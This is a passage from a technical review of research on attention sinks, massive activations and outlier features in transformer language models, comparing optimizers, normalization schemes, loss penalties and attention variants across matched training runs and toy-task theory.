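Bobby He and colleagues found that lowering Adam's learning rate or raising its $\epsilon$ reduces outliers. A larger $\epsilon$ makes Adam scale up small gradients less. For a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$, Adam's update before multiplying by the learning rate is 0.99 with the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ but only 0.09 with $10^{-5}$. In the 7B pre-norm model, this larger $\epsilon$ kept kurtosis below 10 but slowed learning considerably.

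They also used SOAP, an optimizer that applies AdamW in rotated coordinates. Unlike OrthoAdam, SOAP derives the rotation from the gradients and updates it during training.

To separate the two suspects, researchers need to combine each kind of normalization with each optimizer. He and colleagues did this with 125M-parameter models trained on about 12 billion tokens at the same learning rate:

| Block | Kurtosis, AdamW | Kurtosis, SOAP | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, SOAP |
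|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 | 5.1 | 15.40 | 14.80 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 | 14.96 | 14.71 |

Each change lowers the kurtosis, and together they bring it close to its minimum of 1. He and colleagues attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between pre-norm and optimizers like Adam. The table shows that both contribute, but whether they interact depends on whether the reductions are measured as differences or ratios. SOAP lowers kurtosis by 56 points with pre-norm and by 11 with the new block, but the reduction is by a factor of 12 with pre-norm and 10 with the new block. These similar ratios fit two separate effects that multiply.

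In another crossed experiment, Kaul and colleagues kept normalization but varied whether each channel had its own gain. The table gives the kurtosis of the models, which all use softmax-1 and have perplexities between 26.5 and 26.8.

| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 244.7 | 188.4 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per channel | 230.4 | 380.9 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | 140.0 | 3.0 |

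Outliers remain if the model has either Adam or separate gains, and disappear when it has neither. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, so the outliers persisted and LayerNorm did not appear to be a cause.

The attention function also affects outliers. With a single gain and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 323.0 with ordinary softmax and 3.0 with softmax-1. In a Llama-style model with 130M parameters, the kurtosis of tokens after the first was 170.0 with Adam, 169.5 with OrthoAdam alone, and 6.9 with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. These runs contradict Kaul and colleagues' description of first-token attention and outliers as unrelated. The rotation argument doesn't explain the result, because softmax acts on attention scores and doesn't treat any channel of the residual stream differently from the others.

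The two studies also differ on how much a rotated optimizer can reduce kurtosis on its own. SOAP brought it down to 5.1 in a model with LayerNorm and ordinary softmax, whereas OrthoAdam left it at 188.4 in a model with LayerNorm, even though that model also used softmax-1. The studies use different formulas for kurtosis, which may explain part of the gap. SOAP's rotation may also work better than OrthoAdam's random one. Training the same model with both optimizers and computing kurtosis both ways would separate these explanations.

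### Pre-training with Muon

Muon is a recent optimizer that has no separate rescaling for each weight. It writes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths, and then sets all the strengths to 1:

$$U\Sigma V^\top \;\to\; UV^\top$$

If a rotation $R$ turns the gradient $G$ into $RG$, Muon's step changes from $UV^\top$ to $RUV^\top$, so the step rotates in the same way. Muon therefore favours no axes, and the optimizer explanation predicts fewer outliers with it.

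Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. In most runs they kept Adam for the embeddings, because using Muon for them slows training. Some models have an extra learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the output. These matrices can spread outliers from the embeddings over many channels. The last column shows perplexity when the weights, activations, and stored keys and values are all in 4 bits.

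| Optimizer | Single gain | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 80,000 |
| Muon, also for embeddings | No | No | 361.35 | 11.7 | 800,000 |
| Muon | No | No | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 10,000 |
| Muon | Yes | No | 66.69 | 11.2 | 44.2 |
| Muon | No | Yes | 703.23 | 12.3 | 114.6 |
| Muon | Yes | Yes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

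Switching to Muon alone barely helps, and kurtosis is still 361 when Muon also trains the embeddings. This agrees with Kaul and colleagues' finding that changing the optimizer isn't enough while each channel has its own gain. The model with a single gain still has a kurtosis of 67, which probably comes from the embeddings, since adding the extra matrices removes it.

The table has no model that combines Adam with a single gain, so it can't show how much of the improvement depends on Muon. Another useful run would use a single gain and extend Muon to the embeddings. If treating channels separately is the only cause of outliers, that model should have almost none, even without the extra matrices.

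Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe on 1 trillion tokens, and its excess kurtosis stayed near zero. Quantized to 4 bits, the model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while an Adam-trained model averaged 26.5. Training took about 2% longer. Rotating the finished models with QuaRot shrinks the advantage, giving 4-bit perplexities of 14.4 for the new recipe and 16.6 for Adam.

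The model trained with the full recipe still has attention sinks. For a head to form a sink, the first token's key must point in a nearly constant direction, but that direction doesn't have to lie along one channel. A rotation that spreads a value of 2,622 evenly over 4,096 channels leaves 41 in each, too small to count as a massive activation. The optimizer and the gains may therefore explain why extreme values appear in single channels, but not why a model gives the first token a distinctive vector.

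Models described as trained with Muon are usually trained partly with AdamW. The GPT models in *MUON+* (2026) use AdamW for the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalization layers. In *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon* (2026), Muon trains 679 million of the 1.38 billion parameters in one model and 1.61 billion of the 6.44 billion in another, and AdamW trains the rest. Comparing such models with ones trained entirely with Adam therefore tests only part of the optimizer explanation.

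### Penalizing large activations

Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, leave the architecture and optimizer alone and add a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.01 \times \mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|a|}{3}\right)^4\right]$$

The mean is over the activations $a$ in the residual stream after each layer. An activation of 3 adds 1 to the sum being averaged, and an activation of 30 adds 10,000, so the penalty comes almost entirely from extreme values.

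In a GPT-2 model with 124M parameters, the penalty reduced the largest activation during training from 823 to 17 and improved perplexity from 20.0 to 18.7. At 1.6 billion parameters, it reduced the largest activation from 32,889 to 19 and improved perplexity from 13.8 to 12.4. The penalty also made simple training with 8-bit numbers work. A 7B model reached a perplexity of 12.0 with it and 67.1 without it. These runs are strong evidence that GPT-2 models don't need extreme values to predict text well.

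Runs that penalize outliers give limited evidence about their cause, because a penalty can suppress outliers whatever produces them. The penalty also depends on the choice of axes. It is twice as large for the vector (10, 0) as for its rotated version (7.07, 7.07), so a model can lower the penalty by spreading a long vector over more channels instead of shortening it.

Liang and colleagues argue that extreme outliers don't depend on the data. They fed random noise to a trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and still found values above 1,000, whereas the same model with random weights stayed below 10 on real text. They also traced one outlier in a vision transformer to an alignment between the input and the two weight matrices of an MLP. They calculated the outlier's value from this alignment as 884, and the actual value was 880.

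This evidence shows that the trained weights can produce outliers from almost any input. The training data may still matter, because the weights came from training on real text. The alignment also doesn't explain why training produced it. A direct test of the data's role would be to train matched models on data with different statistics and compare their outliers.

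## Theory and small synthetic tasks

Matched runs show which change removes attention sinks or massive activations, but not why. A good theory would explain why and predict the results of untried runs. The four main proposed explanations concern idle attention heads, gradients, the mixing of information between tokens, and the rescaling of activations.

### Sinks in the Bigram-Backcopy task

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, trained transformers with one to three layers on a synthetic task called Bigram-Backcopy. Every sequence begins with a start token, and two rules generate the characters after it, from a vocabulary of 64:

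- After an ordinary character, the next one is random. Its probabilities depend only on the current character and follow the letter pairs in a sample of Shakespeare.
- After a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next one repeats the character before the trigger.

For example, a sequence could begin with the start token and continue "h, a, t, a, n, d, e, d". The second "a" repeats the character before "t", and the second "d" repeats the one before "e".

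A one-layer model with one attention head learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible. Its MLP handles the random characters and its head does the copying. When Guo and colleagues removed the head's output, copying failed, but predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before. At a trigger, the head attends to the character before it. At other characters, where its output isn't needed, the head attends mostly to the start token, whose value vector is the shortest in the sequence.

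### How a sink and a small value reinforce each other

Guo and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified model. Suppose the current character $v$ is an ordinary one, and the MLP already produces the correct log-probabilities $\log p_v$. The head gives the start token a score of $\alpha$ and each of the $M$ other tokens a score of 0. The model's output is then

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

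Here $\beta$ is the start token's value vector, $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ has occurred, $\xi_k$ is the size of that character's value, and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in entry $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The first term already gives the right prediction, so the head makes the prediction worse unless it adds the same amount to every character's score, which doesn't change the output of the final softmax.

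Training can reduce the damage by changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and each change encourages the other:

- If $\beta$ is small, raising $\alpha$ moves attention to a token that does no harm. The remaining error is roughly proportional to $e^{-\alpha}$ and the loss to its square, so $\alpha$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. Solving this gives $\alpha \approx \tfrac12 \ln t$ after training time $t$.
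- If $\alpha$ is large, the head's output is mostly $\beta$, so training removes everything from $\beta$ except a constant. Starting from random values, this makes the vector about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ times shorter.

Under the first rule, ten times as much training adds only 1.15 to the score. In the trained one-layer model, the score did grow roughly logarithmically between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but it then grew faster before levelling off around step 100,000. The theory assumes plain gradient descent and the model was trained with Adam, so an exact match would be surprising.

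The theory also has a gap, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In the simplified model, the loss is at its minimum whenever

$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k$$

for any $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. The start token's value then cancels the other tokens' values exactly, and the model needs no sink. In practice, training ends with a large $\alpha$. A likely reason is that the simplified model treats the counts $M_k$ as the same in every sequence. When they vary, a fixed $\beta$ can't cancel them, and only a large $\alpha$ keeps the head quiet.

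Some cancellation may still happen in large models. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in an 8B Llama model, the sink's value vectors tend to point against those of ordinary tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the researchers scaled the first token's value toward zero. A sink's value is therefore small but not useless, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sink head does nothing.

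### Replacing softmax and Adam

If this explanation is right, sinks should disappear when a head can give every token a weight of zero. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with ReLU in the one-layer model. The ReLU model learned both rules within 200 steps, and the start token's score didn't grow and its value didn't shrink. The unnormalized sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues also had no sinks.

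Guo and colleagues also looked for a toy version of massive activations, an unusually long first-token vector in the residual stream. It appeared only in models with at least three layers. With softmax attention and Adam, the vector's length grew linearly during training. When SGD replaced Adam, the sinks remained but the vector's length stayed ordinary. The long vector also disappeared with ReLU attention.

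The SGD result adds to the evidence on outlier features by showing that the length of the vectors depended on the optimizer. OrthoAdam changes the axes along which Adam rescales its steps, so it tests why large values sit in single channels, but rotating a vector can't change its length. Guo and colleagues measured only length, so their runs can't show whether the long vectors were concentrated in a few channels.

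### Sinks without natural language

Attention sinks don't require natural language, because they also form on Bigram-Backcopy, whose sequences take their letter frequencies from English but contain no grammar or meaning. Softmax attention can produce sinks when a head is useful at some positions and harmful at others, and one token is available to every query. The cause may therefore have more to do with heads being idle at some positions than with anything particular to text.

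However, the toy task makes sinks easy to form because every sequence starts with the same token. In the 60M runs, a fixed first token greatly raised the sink ratio. The model also still predicts the next token, so the experiment doesn't test other objectives.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in larger models. One head in Llama 2 7B attends mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles but not in computer code. Removing its output made predictions much worse on code and had little effect on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues describe a similar head in Gemma 7B that seems to respond to apostrophes. The head's value vector is largest for the apostrophe and smallest for the start token.

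In OLMo 7B, which has public checkpoints, the first token's values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000 while its scores rose. The finished model gave the first token nearly the same score for 128 random query tokens, as the theory predicts for the end of training. These measurements come from one layer and one short text. Guo and colleagues call the evidence for logarithmic growth in large models inconclusive.

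### Why gradients collect at a sink

The idle-head account explains sinks better than it explains massive activations, because in a pre-norm model a vector's length has little direct effect on what the next block computes. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) therefore examines the backward pass, which computes how the loss would change with each activation.

Let $A_{t,s}$ be the attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ the gradient at the head's weighted sum of values for token $t$. The gradient for the value vector of token $s$ is

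$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{t,s}\, g_t$$

A token that many others attend to receives gradients from all of them. Suppose each token in a text of 2,048 gives 60% of its attention to the first. The attention weights that scale these gradients add up to about 1,229 for the first token, compared with an average of 0.4 for the others. The actual difference in gradient size is smaller because gradients from different positions partly cancel.

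Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. They found it in Llama-style models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, and in several released models. Gradients for the first token's keys, and especially its values, were much larger than those for other tokens' keys and values. The first token's query gradient was exactly zero, because that token can attend only to itself, whatever its query is.

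### How a long vector reduces its gradient

RMSNorm gives the same output for $x$ and $cx$, where $c$ is any positive number. If the loss depends on $x$ only through the normalized vector, then $L(cx) = L(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives

$$c\,\nabla L(cx) = \nabla L(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla L(cx) = \frac{\nabla L(x)}{c}$$

A vector ten times as long therefore receives a tenth of the gradient. The full derivative, with $g$ as the gradient at the output of the norm and $\gamma$ as its learned scale, is

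$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\left(I - \frac{x x^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)(\gamma \odot g)$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$, which can only make the gradient shorter. This gives the limit

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\max_c|\gamma_c|\;\|g\|}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}$$

The limit applies to the gradient that flows back through a block. Normalization doesn't reduce the gradient that the residual connection carries around the block.

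Chen and Yao conclude that massive activations are an adaptation to gradient sinks. Their measurements fit the formula well. On a logarithmic plot, the factor by which the norm scales the gradient falls almost in a straight line with slope −1 as the input vector gets longer. But gradient descent lowers the loss, not the size of gradients, so this doesn't explain why the vector grows. The formula suggests a possible reason, which is that the gradient through the norm is perpendicular to $x$, and a perpendicular step makes any vector longer. For example, a step of length 1 takes a vector from length 10 to 10.05. Large gradients would lengthen the vector quickly until its length reduced them. This is only a sketch, because training changes weights that all tokens share and doesn't move $x$ directly.

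### The V-scale test

The gradient account makes a prediction that Chen and Yao could test with matched runs. If massive activations respond to gradient pressure, relieving the pressure should shrink them even when the sinks remain. Their V-scale variant replaces each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v$$

where each head learns its own $C$. Long values pass almost unchanged, and short ones shrink, along with the gradients that flow back through them. When $\|v\|^2$ is a ninth of $C$, only 10% of the gradient perpendicular to $v$ gets through and 28% of the gradient along it. Sink tokens usually have short values, so the change affects them most. The formula for attention weights stays the same.

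V-scale also changes the forward pass, so Chen and Yao added a backward-only control. It uses the original $v$ in the forward pass and applies V-scale's derivative in the backward pass.

In the 0.3B model, V-scale lowered the median gradient concentration at the first token from about 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks stayed strong, and became slightly stronger in several layers, while the first token's vector in the residual stream became clearly shorter. The backward-only control had a similar effect. V-scale also worked at 1B parameters, where perplexity on Wikipedia text was almost unchanged (22.83 with it, 22.84 without). In long texts with several competing facts, the 1B model found facts more reliably with V-scale than without it (62% accuracy against 48% at 8,192 tokens).

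The control is strong evidence that changing the gradients through the values is enough to shrink massive activations, but weaker evidence that ordinary models develop these activations as a shield. The altered updates no longer follow the true gradient of the loss and could affect training in other ways. The SGD result of Guo and colleagues also fits this account poorly, because gradients should collect at a sink under SGD too, but the first token's vector didn't grow.

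McClendon and colleagues tested the shielding formula in their 51M model by removing large channels one at a time. The product of gradient size and root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. The test is weak because removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the product would have changed little even if the gradient hadn't changed.

McClendon and colleagues' other experiment is more informative. While activations were shrinking during training, they enlarged either the massive activation alone or the top 16 channels together, raising the root mean square by the same amount. Further training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second. Training therefore seems to regulate the vector's overall length rather than one special channel. They also point out that the shielding formula sets a minimum length for keeping gradients small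 but no maximum, so it can't explain why growth stops.

### Limiting the mixing of tokens

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep token vectors from becoming too similar as attention mixes them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) extends this account to massive activations, arguing that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the other tokens.

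The second effect could arise because vectors with massive activations are nearly constant after normalization, so the value matrix can map them close to zero. The sink then passes almost nothing to the tokens that attend to it.

In the paper's main test, massive activations were suppressed entirely, and removing the sink token's value vector then brought the sinks back. This fits the mixing account, because a sink without a value vector can't contaminate other tokens. But the idle-head account predicts the same result, because the best place for unneeded attention is a token that adds nothing to the head's output.

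The paper also claims to explain why key and value biases, gates and normalization layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. Qiu and colleagues' gate on the values had this effect, but their separate gates on each head's output also removed nearly all the sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small pilot study. A gate lowered the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, while attention to the sink fell by 17%, which was within the variation between seeds.

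### Rescaling the other channels

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sinks and outliers both serve to control the size of a model's ordinary signals. A high score for one token lowers the softmax weights of all the others, and a large value in one channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the other channels.

The large value remains after normalization, but a small learned scale can then remove it. In one model, the learned scale for the main outlier channel was as low as 0.004, while most other scales were close to 1. This supports the idea that the channel mainly serves to change the size of the other channels.

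The outliers in this account are mainly outlier features, which Qiu and colleagues call residual sinks, rather than massive activations. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have a learned sink term in the softmax, show residual sinks but neither ordinary attention sinks nor massive activations.

The main test is a set of 2B-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens:

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
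|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 100 | Training diverged | – |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Sigmoid instead of Swish in the gated MLP | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Attention gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Attention gate, learned scale before each norm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Attention gate, second gate after each norm | 430 | 1.951 |

Limiting activations without providing another way to rescale made the models worse. Providing one made the activations smaller and the models slightly better. The learned scale before each norm enlarges chosen channels, so the residual stream doesn't have to carry the large values. The gate after each norm rescales the normalized values directly.

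Most of the differences in loss are under 0.02, and without repeated seeds it's hard to know which are real. The clearest increase is with DynamicTanh, but the 7B DynamicTanh model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues predicted text about as well as its baseline. That model trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, whereas the 2B version was stable only at 0.0005, the lowest rate tested and far below its baseline's 0.0043. Rescaling by outliers may therefore matter mainly for stable training at high learning rates. Another problem for this account is that when Liang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with a penalty on large activations, the models lost their outliers and predicted text better.

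Qiu and colleagues say that they did not investigate why a model needs such rescaling in the first place.

### Predictions and results

The table compares the four accounts' predictions with the results of five changes tested in the matched runs. A tick means the prediction agrees with the result, and a cross means it doesn't. Many of the predictions are inferences from an account's central claim, because the papers don't discuss every change.

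| Change | Result | Idle heads | Gradients | Mixing | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm, 60M | Sinks remain; first token's vector is long only before the norm | Sinks remain ✓ | Long vector before the norm ✓ | Sinks remain ✓ | Sinks remain ✓ |
| DynamicTanh, 7B | Sinks remain; activations much smaller; perplexity no worse | Sinks remain ✓ | Smaller activations ✓ | Sinks remain, smaller activations ✓ | Smaller activations ✓, worse perplexity ✗ |
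| Key biases, 60M | Sinks move to the bias; no massive activations | Sinks move ✓ | No massive activations ✓ | No massive activations ✓ | Sinks move ✓ |
| Gate per head, 7B | Few sinks; smaller activations | Few sinks ✓ | Smaller activations ✓ | Smaller activations ✓, sinks remain ✗ | Few sinks, smaller activations ✓ |
| Loss on late positions only, 7B | Fewer sinks; activations ten times larger | No change ✗ | Smaller activations ✗ | More sinks ✗ | No change ✗ |

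The gradient prediction for DynamicTanh follows from the slope of $\tanh$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a channel with a value of 10 passes back only about 0.02% of the gradient it would pass at zero. A value in the thousands would reduce the gradient by almost nothing more, and only in its own channel.

The first four changes do little to distinguish between the explanations, partly because each explanation covers only some of the phenomena. Researchers also knew several of these results before they proposed the explanations. V-scale and the ReLU swap are better evidence, because each is a specific change derived from a theory, and its result agreed with that theory.

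None of the accounts explains the models trained only on late positions. If those models have strong sinks beyond the 64 positions measured, the gradient account could explain their large activations.

The effect of the learning rate in the 60M runs is also unexplained. When Gu and colleagues cut the rate to an eighth and trained for eight times as many steps, the sink ratio fell from 23% to 6%. In the idle-head theory, growth depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. That product was the same in both runs, so the sinks should have been about equally strong.

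## Larger sets of matched models

The 60M and 7B baselines both follow the Llama design, and most of their variants change only one component. Researchers have to vary several components together to test whether the results hold in other designs.

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, did this with 26 models of 7.0 to 8.1 billion parameters, which they call OlmPool. They wanted to know why some model families adapt to long texts more easily than others. Their models differ mainly in four choices, each of which appears in at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families (Olmo comes from the Allen Institute for AI):

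- QK normalization: the model normalizes queries and keys either across all heads of a layer together (layerwise) or in each head separately (headwise).
- Grouped-query attention: several heads share the same keys and values. The usual design has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so the model stores a quarter as many keys and values.
- Sliding windows: in three of every four layers, a token can attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens.
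- Short pre-training context: the training sequences have 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

Some models normalize each block's output instead of its input, which gives $h + \mathrm{Norm}(F(h))$. Training with this placement always diverged without QK normalization, so every OlmPool model with this placement uses QK normalization.

Bertsch and colleagues trained all 26 models on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rate schedule. They also used the same initial weights where the designs allowed it. They then adjusted the rotary encoding for longer texts and trained each model on another 10 billion tokens, in sequences of about 64,000 tokens.

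They also widened the MLPs of models with grouped-query attention to make up for the lost parameters. In a layer with 4,096 channels, going from 32 to 8 key-value heads removes as many weights as 2,048 extra hidden units add to a gated MLP:

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 3{,}072 = 3 \times 4{,}096 \times 2{,}048 = 25{,}165{,}824$$

The four choices allow 16 combinations, and the 26 models cover 12 of them.

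### Choices that compound

The main test is HELMET, a long-text benchmark that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples. Scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The table groups the models by how many of the four choices they contain.

| Choices in the model | Models | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54.4 | – |
| 1 | 5 | 52.1 | 48.7 to 56.4 |
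| 2 | 13 | 46.6 | 42.8 to 51.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 36.3 | 29.9 to 42.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 38.4 | 36.9 to 39.9 |

The number of choices accounts for 67% of the variation in scores, or 61% when Bertsch and colleagues predicted each model from the other 25. However, the scores don't fall by a fixed amount per choice. Four of the pre-norm models without QK normalization show how two choices interact:

| | 32 key-value heads | 8 key-value heads |
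|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Sliding windows | 53.7 | 44.8 |

Compared with the model that has neither change, each change alone lowers the score by two points or less, but both together lower it by 9.6. A researcher whose baseline has 32 key-value heads would conclude that sliding windows are nearly harmless. With 8 key-value heads, as in Llama 3, adding sliding windows lowers the score by 7.6 points.

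Attention windows can also hurt models that don't use grouped-query attention. Of two models with 32 key-value heads and a pre-training context of 4,096 tokens, the one without windows scored 42.9 and the one with them scored 35.0. The windows were as long as the training sequences, so they couldn't have restricted attention during pre-training. The drop presumably arose later, when the model had to learn to use longer texts.

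The effect of QK normalization varies too. Adding it lowers the score by 1.0 point in the Llama 3 design and by 7.4 points in a pre-norm model with sliding windows and 32 key-value heads. At 64,000 tokens, the drops are closer, at 6.0 and 8.7 points.

### Chance differences between runs

OlmPool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights. Their HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points, or 3.3 on average. Bertsch and colleagues estimate that sliding windows and a short training context each have an effect of one to two points, which is therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

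Reusing the initial weights doesn't remove this noise. In two other pairs with the same initial weights, one model in each pair used 8-bit numbers for part of its training. The 8-bit model scored 3.9 points higher in one pair and 0.8 points lower in the other, and Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the difference is pure noise.

The large effects are better supported. The worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of long-text training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion. The gap between two of the designs also persisted when Bertsch and colleagues pre-trained them on up to 2 trillion tokens.

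The released Llama 3 adapts to long texts more easily than Olmo 3, and OlmPool can test whether Llama 3's architecture is the reason. When trained on the same data, the Llama 3 design scored 52.4, the Olmo 3 design 47.5 and the Qwen 3 design 46.9. This supports the idea that architecture is the reason, but gaps of about five points are only slightly larger than the largest score difference caused by changing the initial weights.

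### Equal loss and unequal ability

The models looked much alike before the long-text training. Their final pre-training loss accounts for only 29% of the variation in later HELMET scores, and their average score on 16 short benchmarks accounts for 17%. Even scores on HELMET's own tasks at 8,000 tokens, measured before the long-text training, account for only 32%. The loss during long-text training accounts for the least, at 6%.

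A likely reason is that nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. If 1% of tokens depend on distant text, and a variant's loss on those tokens is 1.0 higher, its average loss rises by only 0.01, which is less than many of the gaps researchers accept between matched models.

The percentages are low partly because the models are so similar. Loss would predict long-context scores better in a set that included badly trained models. Matching variants on loss therefore still excludes failed runs, but it doesn't show that two models have the same abilities or use attention in the same way.

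This weakens one conclusion of the 7B study. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from perplexity that sinks and massive activations can each be suppressed without degrading language modelling. A variant could match the baseline's perplexity and still be much worse at using long texts. To test whether sinks are useful, researchers would have to measure the abilities sinks might support, as Qiu and colleagues did when they tested their gated models at 128,000 tokens.

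### Attention sinks in OlmPool

Bertsch and colleagues measured attention in 100 long documents, at positions from 1,000 to 32,000. They counted all attention to the first 100 visible tokens as sink attention, so their figures aren't comparable with sink ratios.

Models with QK normalization had weaker sinks. Among models without it, those with sliding windows had weaker sinks in their full-attention layers. Models with stronger sinks tended to have better long-context scores, and sink strength accounted for 38% of the variation in those scores. This doesn't show that sinks help, because QK normalization and sliding windows could each weaken sinks and separately harm long-context ability. Gated models can also do well on long texts with hardly any sink.

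QK normalization might weaken sinks by limiting attention scores. With headwise normalization, learned scales of 1 and a head size of 128, a query and a key each have length $\sqrt{128}$, so their score can't exceed

$$\frac{\sqrt{128}\,\sqrt{128}}{\sqrt{128}} = \sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$$

If all other tokens score 0, a token needs a score of 5.0 to get 70% of the attention among 64 tokens, but 11.2 among 32,000. QK normalization limits these scores, so a sink can form easily in a short text, but in a very long one the query and key must point in almost exactly the same direction. Learned scales can raise the limit, and layerwise normalization allows some heads higher scores than others. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the sink ratio on only 64 tokens, which could explain why it stayed at 42.0% in the 7B variant with QK normalization.

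Models with QK normalization also put less attention on a relevant passage hidden in a long document. Bertsch and colleagues found that this attention was only weakly related to benchmark scores, so it explains little of the difference in ability.

### Replacing QK normalization

QK normalization remains popular because it keeps training stable by limiting attention scores. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, looked for another way to limit the scores. They argue that the lengths of queries and keys carry useful information:

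$$q_i \cdot k_j = \|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}$$

A longer query makes a token's attention more concentrated, and a longer key strengthens that token's scores, whether positive or negative. QK normalization removes most of this variation. Their replacement, QK-MAP, passes the input through sines and cosines before computing queries and keys:

$$\Phi(x) = [\cos(xW_p+b),\ \sin(xW_p+b)], \qquad q = \Phi(x)W_Q, \qquad k = \Phi(x)W_K$$

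The squares of each sine and cosine pair add up to 1, so $\Phi(x)$ has the same length for every input. Attention scores therefore can't grow with the input, although they can still grow if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ do. The models in the main comparison also add a learned multiple of $x$ to $\Phi(x)$, but the scores remain limited because $x$ has already passed through RMSNorm.

The earlier RMSNorm also weakens the argument for QK-MAP. Tao and colleagues show that $\Phi$ preserves information about the length of $x$, but RMSNorm has already made that length nearly constant. The lengths of ordinary queries and keys still vary because the weight matrices stretch some directions more than others.

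Models with standard attention, QK normalization and QK-MAP were trained at five sizes, using the same data order and seeds. At each size, their parameter counts are within 0.033% of each other. The table gives the validation losses.

| Size | Training tokens | Standard | QK normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190M | 2B | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370M | 4B | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760M | 8B | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
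| 1B | 10B | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7B | 20B | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

QK normalization improves the loss by 0.09 in the smallest model and makes practically no difference from 760M upward. The advantage of QK-MAP over standard attention shrinks from 0.21 to 0.03. Researchers who trained only the smallest models would have greatly overestimated both benefits for larger models. However, each result comes from one seed, and the 7B models were trained on only about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 for the others.

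Standard attention reached a normal loss at every size, so these runs can't show whether QK-MAP prevents the instability that QK normalization is meant to prevent. Testing that would take runs long enough, or learning rates high enough, to make standard attention fail.

Tao and colleagues tested whether the 190M models use key lengths by swapping the lengths between texts without changing the keys' directions. Swapping the length of the whole key across all heads raised the loss by 0.188 with standard attention, 0.194 with QK-MAP and almost nothing with QK normalization. Swapping lengths in each head separately raised it by 0.628 even with QK normalization. Layerwise QK normalization fixes only the total length, so models can still use how that length is divided among heads.

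The metric for the 7B models is the average percentage of attention on the first token. The second column shows what that percentage would be if attention were spread evenly.

| Text length | Even spread | Standard | QK normalization | QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.68 | 22.53 | 21.11 | 20.49 |
| 64 | 7.41 | 14.84 | 14.31 | 13.29 |
| 128 | 4.24 | 9.59 | 9.73 | 8.50 |
| 256 | 2.39 | 6.12 | 6.52 | 5.40 |
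| 512 | 1.33 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 3.36 |

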